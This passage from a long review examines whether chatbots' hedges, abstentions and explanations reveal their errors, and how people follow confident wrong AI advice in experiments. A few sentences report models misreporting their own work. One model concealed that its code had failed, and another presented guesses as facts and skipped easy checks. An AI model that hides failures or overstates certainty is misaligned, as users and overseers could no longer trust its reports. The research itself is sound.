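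People have learned to discount some signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard thinks a chatbot's signals are harder to discount because they look as if they took effort. The chatbot also answers the user's own question and has no visible motive. Users may therefore apply the confidence heuristic to it as they would to a well-informed friend.

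Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when users know the subject, compare several sources, have been warned that the system may be unreliable, or repeatedly get clear feedback about its errors. He also allows that people may learn to discount a chatbot's fluency, as they learned to be sceptical of advertising during the twentieth century.

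His most surprising suggestion, which he labels a speculation, is that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable than others. They use chatbots more, may overestimate their ability to spot mistakes, and may be better at finding reasons for what a chatbot has led them to believe. Price and Stone's result fits this suggestion, but Palmeira and Heath's counts against it, as does the finding by Jones and colleagues that people who enjoyed thinking hard were best at resisting persuasion.

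A simpler explanation for misplaced trust in chatbots may be that users seldom learn about the chatbots' errors. In the weight-guessing study, people without feedback followed confident advisers who were wrong five times out of five, and those advisers were supposedly human. If this is the main reason, people would also put too much trust in any other adviser whose mistakes stayed hidden, and we wouldn't need to suppose that machines get past human vigilance in a special way.

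Maynard proposes testing whether people find AI-written text more credible than equally fluent human writing, and whether adding hedges and hesitations makes it less credible. Maynard also suggests following users over time to see whether experiencing errors makes them suitably sceptical. This would show more about ordinary use than a study in which people repeatedly receive advice from a model that is always wrong.

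None of these tests would fully separate his hypothesis from the simpler explanation, but an experiment that varied both fluency and feedback might. Users would get equally accurate answers in either polished or halting prose, and half of them would learn after each answer whether it was right. If users who got feedback still trusted the polished answers more, fluency would be misleading people in the way Maynard suggests. If only users without feedback trusted them more, the missing feedback would be the more likely cause.

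## Whether a model's wording separates its right answers from its wrong ones

If a chatbot said "perhaps" whenever it was guessing, users would know which answers to check. How far they can rely on its wording depends on how much more often it hedges when it is wrong than when it is right. If it hedges 20% of its answers in both cases, a hedge doesn't help users find the errors. If it hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, a hedge is a useful warning because it is twelve times as common on wrong answers.

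Researchers often summarize this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 means every wrong answer sounds less sure than every right one, and 0.5 means tone is no better than a coin toss for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot that hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones would score about 0.78.

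### How often models hedge their mistakes

Sadi and colleagues measured whether wording separated right answers from wrong ones in five models, using 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers didn't ask the models how sure they were, so any hedges were ones an ordinary user would have seen.

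The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pair a wrong answer with a right one at random, the wrong one alone is hedged about 22% of the time and the right one alone about 8%. In the other 70% of pairs, both or neither are hedged. Counting those ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57. The published figure, which also takes account of words like "definitely", is 0.56.

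When the question was incomplete, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed what the user meant, and the share of their answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed.

Hedges were also less informative on the incomplete questions. The models hedged right answers twice as often as on complete questions (16.4% against 8.2%), but wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%). A hedge was therefore 2.7 times as common on wrong answers as on right ones when the question was complete, but only 1.7 times when it was incomplete.

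### What a reader should conclude from a hedge

Across both forms of the questions, about 44% of the answers the models attempted were wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

(0.44 × 0.247) / (0.44 × 0.247 + 0.56 × 0.111) ≈ 64%.

The same calculation for an unhedged answer gives about a 40% chance of error, down from 44%. A reader should therefore become noticeably more doubtful on seeing a hedge, but only slightly more trusting on seeing none.

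In 1,000 such answers, 171 would have a hedge, and 109 of those would be wrong. Checking those 171 would catch more errors than checking 171 answers at random, which would catch about 75. But 331 of the 440 errors would be in answers without a hedge.

The table shows how the result changes for more accurate models, assuming that they hedge the same shares of their right and wrong answers.

| Answers wrong overall | Hedged answers wrong | Unhedged answers wrong |
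|---|---|---|
| 44% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 9% |
| 2% | 4% | 2% |

At 90% accuracy, four out of five hedged answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers, a user who ignored every hedged one would lose about 100 right answers and avoid about 25 wrong ones. Ignoring them is worthwhile only if a false belief does more than four times as much harm as a true belief does good.

The figures from Sadi and colleagues may not carry over to the chatbots most people use. All five models had openly available weights, and the researchers turned off or minimized reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. They also instructed the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging. Some of the questions came from a test designed to elicit common falsehoods, so the error rate was probably much higher than in ordinary use. Because the researchers grouped "likely"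 with flat statements, they may have missed some mild warnings.

Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5%. A user who has learned how often one chatbot hedges its mistakes can't assume that another hedges as often.

### Declining to answer

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

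If the two models knew roughly the same amount, the newer one avoided 49 of the 75 wrong answers in every 100 questions by declining, and lost only 2 of the 24 right ones. It would then have declined about 65% of the questions it would have got wrong and 8% of those it would have got right, a ratio of about eight to one. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, the ratio for hedges was only about two to one. The eight-to-one estimate is rough because it compares two different models. But declining at random would have produced the same results only if the newer model knew nearly twice as many of the answers as o4-mini, which seems unlikely.

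On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-thinking-mini. Some newer benchmarks also penalize wrong answers. One is AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025). Its main index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. Applied to the SimpleQA results, this scoring would give o4-mini −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

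Under this rule, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above 50%. For a lawyer who thinks a false belief does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, it should answer only when *p* is above 90%. The index also doesn't depend on wording. If the answer is wrong, "perhaps 1930" and "definitely 1930" both lose a point, so a developer could raise a model's score a lot without making its tone any more informative.

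### The strongest models

Published results for the leading models mostly cover how often they are wrong or decline to answer, and only occasionally how sure they sound. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but the term "hallucination rate" has several meanings. Artificial Analysis uses it for the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. By that definition, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 99%, although it got only 75% of the questions wrong.

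The only subsection on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "cases flagged by users". If the 4.2% comes from such cases, it leaves out errors that no user noticed, which likely include the most convincing ones.

Anthropic's models have not improved steadily. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model did better than any other Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty, which the summary takes to include not guessing when confidence is low. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarizes Anthropic's account of 886 sessions of internal use, reports that the later Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. In July 2026 Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure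 about.

In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the extra answers were about as likely to be wrong as right. A user could not tell which answers the earlier model would have declined to give.

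A model can also be overconfident when it judges its own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on biological problems. The report called the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. A user without expertise would find it much harder to check whether an idea is new than to look up a date.

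### Whether the words follow the model's own confidence

A model's hedges might look uninformative only because the model uses them differently from people. One model might write "perhaps" when it is 90% confident and another when it is 50% confident. A user of either model could still learn what the word meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions, telling the models to hedge when uncertain.

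The researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. If eight out of ten did not, the confidence was 0.8. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think", to find how confident that model was, on average, when it used the phrase.

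Within one set of questions, the phrases kept their meanings fairly well. Depending on the model, a phrase's average confidence differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set of questions, the gap grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. So a user who learned how much confidence "probably" signals in GPT-5's answers about history could be badly misled by the same word in an answer about medicine.

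Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with a gap of 0.12 on different questions, but its phrases differed little in meaning. Within a typical set of questions, the spread of their averages was only 8% of the overall average. If its phrases averaged 0.80, a typical one would be about 0.06 higher or lower. A user is unlikely to misread such phrases but can't learn much from them. Within each family of models, larger ones generally used phrases more consistently but did not distinguish better between levels of confidence.

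Most models' phrases ranked in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. So a reader can learn something from whether these models hedge, but much less from whether they use "perhaps" or "probably".

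### Putting a known number into words

Models might also hedge badly because they are poor at putting probabilities into words, even when they have the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models lists of estimated probabilities (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on) for events such as floods. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

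The researchers scored each model's choice of phrases from 0 to 1, giving high scores to models that used stronger phrases for larger values and used the whole range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched the meanings experts had given them. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases, such as "somewhat certain", however closely the estimates agreed. Stating the likelihood and the strength of the evidence outright did not improve the scores, so the models seem to struggle with choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

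The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Even in the least certain predictions, the estimates typically varied by no more than about seven percentage points, so a sensible person might have used the same two or three phrases for nearly all of them and also scored badly. When the researchers used a different measure of uncertainty, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Because the researchers supplied the numbers, the test does not show how well a model expresses doubt about its own answers. But GPT-5.4's success with likelihood suggests that a strong model can match words to probabilities when it is given them.

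### Missing information or unspoken information

A model may sound sure of a wrong answer because nothing inside it distinguishes that answer from a right one, or because something does but the model's wording doesn't reflect the difference. Both happen, but the evidence suggests that models could convey a good deal more than their wording does. Liu and Cohan found that internal confidence usually ranged from near 0 to near 1 within a set of questions, while the average meanings of the phrases expressing confidence stayed close together. GPT-5-thinking-mini's abstentions also suggest that something in the model separated many of its likely errors from its right answers. Training can make the wording reflect more of this internal difference.

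In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the model gave 1930 a probability of only 4%. If a user asked the question ten times, most of the replies would give 1932. The model's probabilities reflect this doubt, but the sentence "It opened in 1930" does not. The same is probably true of a wrong date for an obscure footbridge, since a model that is guessing tends to give different years when asked again.

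Sometimes a model's output conflicts with information it has. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to make false claims of this kind when a developer instructed it to and it rated the harm as low. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal that its code had failed, though the report's headline doesn't state what it was compared with. If a model reports "all tests pass" after its code has failed, the user is worse off than with an honest guess.

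Other errors leave no such trace. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model may repeat it in every reply and assign it a high internal probability each time. Checking whether replies agree, or training the model to report its confidence faithfully, would then make the error look more certain. Hedging can warn users about a model's guesses, but they need an outside source to catch a mistake it makes consistently.

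## How people respond to sure and fluent wrong answers from a machine

Users can learn from a model's wording that an answer may be wrong only if they respond to that wording. If people believed "perhaps 1930" as readily as "it opened in 1930", developers would gain nothing by teaching models to hedge their guesses. If a hedge made people reject an answer outright, they would reject correct answers whenever the model hedged them.

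### The tone of a single answer

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 American adults to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. People used a slider to rate how likely a claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. Then they read a reply from an AI and moved the slider again. Some replies hedged ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), some stated the answer flatly, and some added emphatic words such as "undoubtedly". The replies were also either sparse, with one fact and one citation, or detailed, with at least two of each plus statistics.

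Flat replies shifted beliefs the most, by an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for emphatic replies and 10.6 for hedged ones. Compared with hedged replies, flat ones roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, while emphatic ones made no reliable difference. Wu and colleagues call the flat tone "medium confidence" and suggest that overconfidence may make a reply less persuasive. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because their analysis compared flat and emphatic replies only with hedged ones, not with each other. But it seems safe to say that emphatic words such as "undoubtedly" added little or nothing to a reply's persuasiveness.

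Removing words like "undoubtedly" would therefore do little to make a chatbot's errors less convincing, and Sadi and colleagues found that few wrong answers contain them anyway. The typical confident error has the flat tone that swayed people most in this experiment. Wu and colleagues' model used that tone by default, leaving out words like "might".

Hedging also had a drawback. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this, and the share of people on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its replies. The figures for tone combine facts and opinions, but if they hold for facts alone, hedging reduced the shift towards the truth by about a third. Liu and colleagues found no such drawback when they counted hedging words in their quiz chats, but their persuaders chose their own words. Here the researchers varied the tone and kept the content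 the same, which is a better test.

Some readers moved away from the AI's answer, after 22.7% of hedged replies and about 17.5% of the others. This was partly because people misread which side the AI was on in about one trial in ten, whatever the tone. Moving away is not a mistake on matters of opinion, but a reader who takes "perhaps 1932" as evidence against 1932 would have been better off without the reply.

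The experiment can't show how well hedges protect people from wrong answers, because none of the factual replies was wrong. Each participant also saw all three tones within about half an hour, which may have made the hedges stand out more than they would in ordinary use.

Detailed replies also more than doubled the odds that people would change sides, compared with sparse ones. That is welcome when the details are true, but a language model can also add citations to a false answer, as the lawyers in the Mata case discovered. People also trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if it gives them misinformation, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

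### Access to wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people who don't know an answer still leave the question open when a machine offers them one. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about films and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box blank.

The researchers wanted questions that a language model would get wrong, so they asked about visual details too minor for people to have written much about online. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and another was about the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which was easy to build into the survey and got these questions wrong almost every time. Better-known models made fewer mistakes. In July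 2026, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all missed Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, but they were often right about the other films.

In the first experiment, people questioned the model live, but about one request in ten failed, so for the later experiments the researchers saved three replies to each question and showed people one at random. The replies were short and mostly flat, and many included supporting details. One said that Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, and that the car reflects her practical nature. Another described the hair of Agatha in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and gave her a pentagram-shaped birthmark on her neck. In the film, the birthmark is on her face and shaped like Mexico. Many of the replies were therefore defended errors, although nobody had told the model to mislead.

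In the first experiment with saved replies, people without access to the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for advice. The last three experiments also measured accuracy. Among people with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that asked about it.

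The share of right answers fell by two thirds. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered it, so people must also have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The saved replies give an idea of how closely people followed the advice. Two of the 18 contained an answer that the researchers' marking key accepted. One said that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, and the other that the *Beckham* uniform is white with dark blue trim. The uniform is actually white and red, but the key accepted "white". Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11%, or about 6% if copying the blue trim made the second answer wrong. People actually scored 9.2%, which is within that range.

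In the last three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results of the fourth experiment, in which people were reminded of these terms before every question. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Group | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
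| No AI, no money at stake | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, money at stake | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI, money at stake | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined to answer more often. Even so, under the payment rule, people with AI access would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it. Anyone could have avoided a loss by leaving every box blank. In the fifth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, and the results were much the same.

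The fall in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible reliance on a tool that participants believed was good. Marcoccia and colleagues reject this explanation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they never found out how they had done. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%, and people who had found chatbots reliable about films could reasonably have expected better odds than that. The experiments show how readily people follow a machine's answer, but not that following it was foolish.

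The researchers acknowledge that they did not test advice that was usually right. With such advice, people would probably decline to answer just as rarely, and they would benefit from it. The lost right answers are harder to excuse, because someone who remembered a red and white uniform had evidence against the chatbot and seems to have given that evidence too little weight.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the confident tone. The experiments did not compare confident advice with hedged advice, so people might have copied "perhaps a Fiat 500" almost as often. The marking counted a tentative answer such as "green?" the same as a firm one. But the confidence ratings suggest that people believed the answers they copied and were not just filling in the box.

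### When the same adviser keeps being wrong

Participants in the film experiments had no chance to learn that the advice was bad, but Jones and colleagues gave some people that chance. In each of their four experiments, participants briefly discussed five questions in a row with an adviser. On the first four questions, which established its track record, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. It argued for the participant's answer on two of these questions and against it on the other two. On the fifth question, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question (ground-truth feedback).

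The table shows how often the adviser persuaded people on the fifth question in the first three experiments, which used students and the language model GPT-4.5. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about, and the adviser was right half the time. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

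| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: sure students, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: sure students, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: sure students, bare message | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: sure students, bare message | No | 19% | – | 16% |

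People learned to trust a good adviser more than a bad one when they got feedback, but showed no sign of learning without it. In the third experiment, the always-wrong adviser did better than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

Feedback did not protect everyone. In the first experiment, 61% of students accepted the adviser's fifth answer after seeing that its first four were all wrong. Some were so unsure that they would have changed their minds anyway, but the researchers estimated that about 40% would switch by chance on these questions, so the adviser's arguments still had some effect. When students were sure of a right answer, an adviser they knew had always been wrong persuaded 21% of them, which was not reliably more than chance.

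People's opinions of the adviser reflected its accuracy better than their behaviour did. Students in the first experiment rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, students without feedback noticed that the always-right adviser said fewer incorrect things, yet they followed it no more than the others. Sah and colleagues found a similar pattern with human advisers, whose confident errors damaged their credibility more clearly than their influence. Users who say they know a machine makes things up may therefore still believe its next answer.

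The students were also poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. They thought the adviser that was always wrong was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. It had been instructed to mislead them, and could have answered correctly without those instructions.

### What a good record does to the next error

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Consistent with this, students who got no feedback accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time when they felt unsure, which left little room for trust to grow.

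The third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. Students began the fifth question with a right answer, in which they were 95% confident on average. An adviser that had been right four times talked 38% of those who had received no feedback out of that answer, and 67% of those who had received feedback. The researchers did not test this difference, but it is large. Learning that the adviser had been right before seems to have made its first error more convincing. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of people who had no experience of it and 90% of those who had seen it get four answers right.

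A commercial chatbot is much more like an adviser that errs after four right answers than one that is always wrong. The 38% and 67% figures are therefore probably a better guide to the effect of an ordinary confident error than the more striking result that an always-wrong model stays persuasive. Both figures apply to people who already knew the right answer. When students were unsure, an adviser with a perfect record, confirmed by feedback, persuaded 96% of them to accept a false answer.

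As a model improves, people may find each remaining error harder to resist. This complicates the case for concentrating on accuracy, but the gain from having fewer errors is probably larger. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, so that it makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers instead of 100. Even if its better record led users to accept 67% of its errors instead of 38%, they would accept about 13 errors instead of 38.

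Students learned from feedback to follow a good adviser more than a bad one even when the adviser gave only a one-line verdict, which leaves no room for rapport. The effect was not significantly smaller than in conversation. Students may simply have learned how well the adviser's verdict predicted the right answer. If so, conversation makes an adviser more persuasive without much changing how well people learn from its record.

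### Machines and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 50%.

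Past accuracy also made more difference to how persuasive GPT-5 was than to how persuasive human advisers were. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right on every earlier question and 55% if it had been right on half of them. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The choice of human advisers may explain this odd-looking result. They were other participants recruited online, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. About half the time, they had chosen the other answer themselves. They often knew too little to explain even a correct answer. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. People may be less willing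 to follow an adviser again if the adviser gave obviously bad reasons for a correct answer.

The comparison therefore shows that GPT-5 argues better than a typical stranger on questions of this kind. It doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot over a tour guide or a doctor, or that they defer to an adviser because they think it is a machine. About half the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no reliable difference to whether the adviser persuaded them.

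GPT-5 made few false statements when it argued for true answers. Nearly half of them came up in a question that compared the smoothness of a billiard ball with that of an Earth shrunk to the same size. In one example, GPT-5 said Everest would be about 0.15 mm tall at that scale, when the correct figure is about 0.04 mm. Someone who accepted the whole argument would have picked up a false belief about Everest along with the true answer.

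### When the truth had an advantage

If true arguments are more convincing than false ones, people have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from all four experiments. In these conversations, a model argued against the participant, and the model's record could not distort the comparison. The model persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

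According to the researchers' statistical model, the machine was more successful at correcting people than at misleading them by only about 1 percentage point when they were 50% confident in their first answer, but by 17 points when they were 90% confident. Most of this difference came from people who were right to begin with. The machine's estimated success rate at misleading them was 82% at 50% confidence and 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who started with a wrong answer, its estimated success rate at correcting them fell only from 83% to 77%.

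Being sure of a right answer helps, but feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right. In these experiments, people gave only about a fifth of their first answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more questions right on their own but were no better at resisting the adviser.

Part of the advantage of true answers came from models giving up on false ones. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. Models abandoned a true answer in only 1 of 1,467 conversations. In the 677 combined conversations, a model gave up its assigned answer 12 times, and excluding those conversations put the overall advantage just below statistical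 significance. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and left out the sourdough question, the model never gave up an assigned answer in 702 conversations.

These experiments give another reason to doubt that the truth would have the same advantage when a chatbot makes an ordinary mistake. The true answer was also the one the model would normally have given, and that, rather than its truth, may be why the model argued better for it. A chatbot that has the wrong date for a footbridge would normally give that date, so it might defend it as well as it defends its correct answers.

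The human advisers' results are some evidence against this worry. The advisers persuaded people of true answers about as often when they had got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%). For them, at least, the truth was easier to defend even if they hadn't believed it at first. There is no similar result for the models, because their instructions determined which side they took.

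### How far the results carry

All these questions were hard for the people who answered them. Students in the first three of Jones's experiments got about 49% of the two-option questions right on their own, which is no better than guessing, and the film questions were obscure by design. People would presumably resist a wrong answer more often on a subject they knew well. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so the results for unsure people may be fairly typical of ordinary use.

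The effect of the instructions to mislead is harder to judge. GPT-4.5 had instructions never to change its answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot may withdraw a mistake when someone questions it. But Step 3.5 Flash had no instructions to persuade anyone, and people copied its mistakes about as closely as they could have. So people will accept a wrong answer that wasn't designed to persuade them, at least when they don't know the subject. It is less certain that an ordinary mistake would lead two thirds of people to give up a right answer they felt sure of, even if the chatbot's earlier advice had been good.

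The evidence about learning without feedback comes from students at one American university, who took part for course credit and gained nothing by answering correctly. Older adults in the fourth experiment also benefited from feedback, but everyone in that experiment received it, so the results can't show what happens without feedback. Higher stakes might make people more careful. In the film experiments, a payment of 10 cents a question helped a little, though the lawyers in the Mata case had their reputations at stake and still filed the invented decisions.

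Jones and colleagues also measured beliefs straight after each conversation. Some students may have gone back to their old answers a week later, and others may have repeated the new ones to their friends.

These studies probably differ most from ordinary life in that people at home can look things up. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people kept relying on chatbots' answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did, so an average acceptance rate can combine a group that catches most errors with one that catches almost none.

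Yazan and colleagues also found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers, which fits the link Jones and colleagues found between flattery and persuasion. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. This is some evidence against Magnus's view that asking several chatbots is hardly better than asking one, although people who consult more than one may just be more careful.

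## What happens when people ask for reasons or object

Someone who doubts a chatbot's date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge may not bother to check a guidebook. Asking the chatbot "How do you know?" or telling it the date is wrong is easier, but neither reliably shows whether the date is right.

### Asking for reasons

When a user asks a model why it said 1930, it has no log to check, so it is likely to give a reason that supports the date. A model's *reasoning trace*, the working it writes out before answering, can affect the answer. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that traces are not a faithful record of how a model reached its answer. The paper adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace.

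Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied these subjects but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems. Each problem came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time, and participants earned 25 cents whenever they judged correctly whether it was right. One group of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: the reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. Participants didn't have to ask for the explanations, so the study only approximates what happens when a user asks for one.

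| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The one-sided argument slightly increased people's acceptance of wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers much more. Palod and colleagues call the figure in the last column "false trust", and it was highest among people who saw no explanation. They write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased" false trust, which is the opposite of what their figures show.

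The groups were also small. Each judged about 100 wrong answers, so differences of up to about 14 percentage points in the third column could be due to chance. Every difference in that column is within this range, including the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided arguments. The increase in acceptance of right answers, from 60.4% to 74.0%, is near the limit of what chance could produce.

If the figures are roughly right, a one-sided explanation is worth having in more cases than its critics suggest. It led people to accept about 14 more of every 100 right answers and about 4 more of every 100 wrong ones. With a model that is right half the time, the explanation does more good than harm as long as the harm from a false belief is less than about 3.6 times the benefit of a true one. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit would be about 32 times, provided people responded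 the same way.

Giving arguments for and against the answer was the only addition that clearly improved both figures. Acceptance rose by about 7 points for right answers and fell by about 7 for wrong ones, so two-sided arguments are better than the answer alone at any accuracy. Whether they are better than a one-sided argument depends on how often the model is right, because the case against a right answer stops some people from accepting it. At 90% accuracy, switching from one-sided to two-sided arguments would lose between five and six right acceptances in every 100 answers and avoid about one wrong one. Someone settling a bet would be better off with the one-sided argument, but a lawyer looking for precedents would probably prefer both sides.

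Participants also said how familiar each problem was. When they had no idea how to solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, and those who saw a one-sided argument 51.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Two-sided arguments raised the figure to 56.7% and reasoning traces to 58.9%. So the one-sided argument barely helped the people who depended on it most. People who said they knew the answer did best without any explanation, at 80.0%, and worst with two-sided arguments, at 61.5%, though few judgements fell into this category.

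After each problem, people rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the arguments came from DeepSeek V3, which wrote them after a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced the answers and the traces.

A messy trace may even be useful as a warning that the answer is wrong. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of the answers with such traces were wrong. One-sided arguments gave no such warning, since people who found them unhelpful judged exactly half the answers correctly. A chatbot that turns confused working into a tidy explanation may be removing one of the few signs of trouble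 a reader could notice.

### Explanations of false claims

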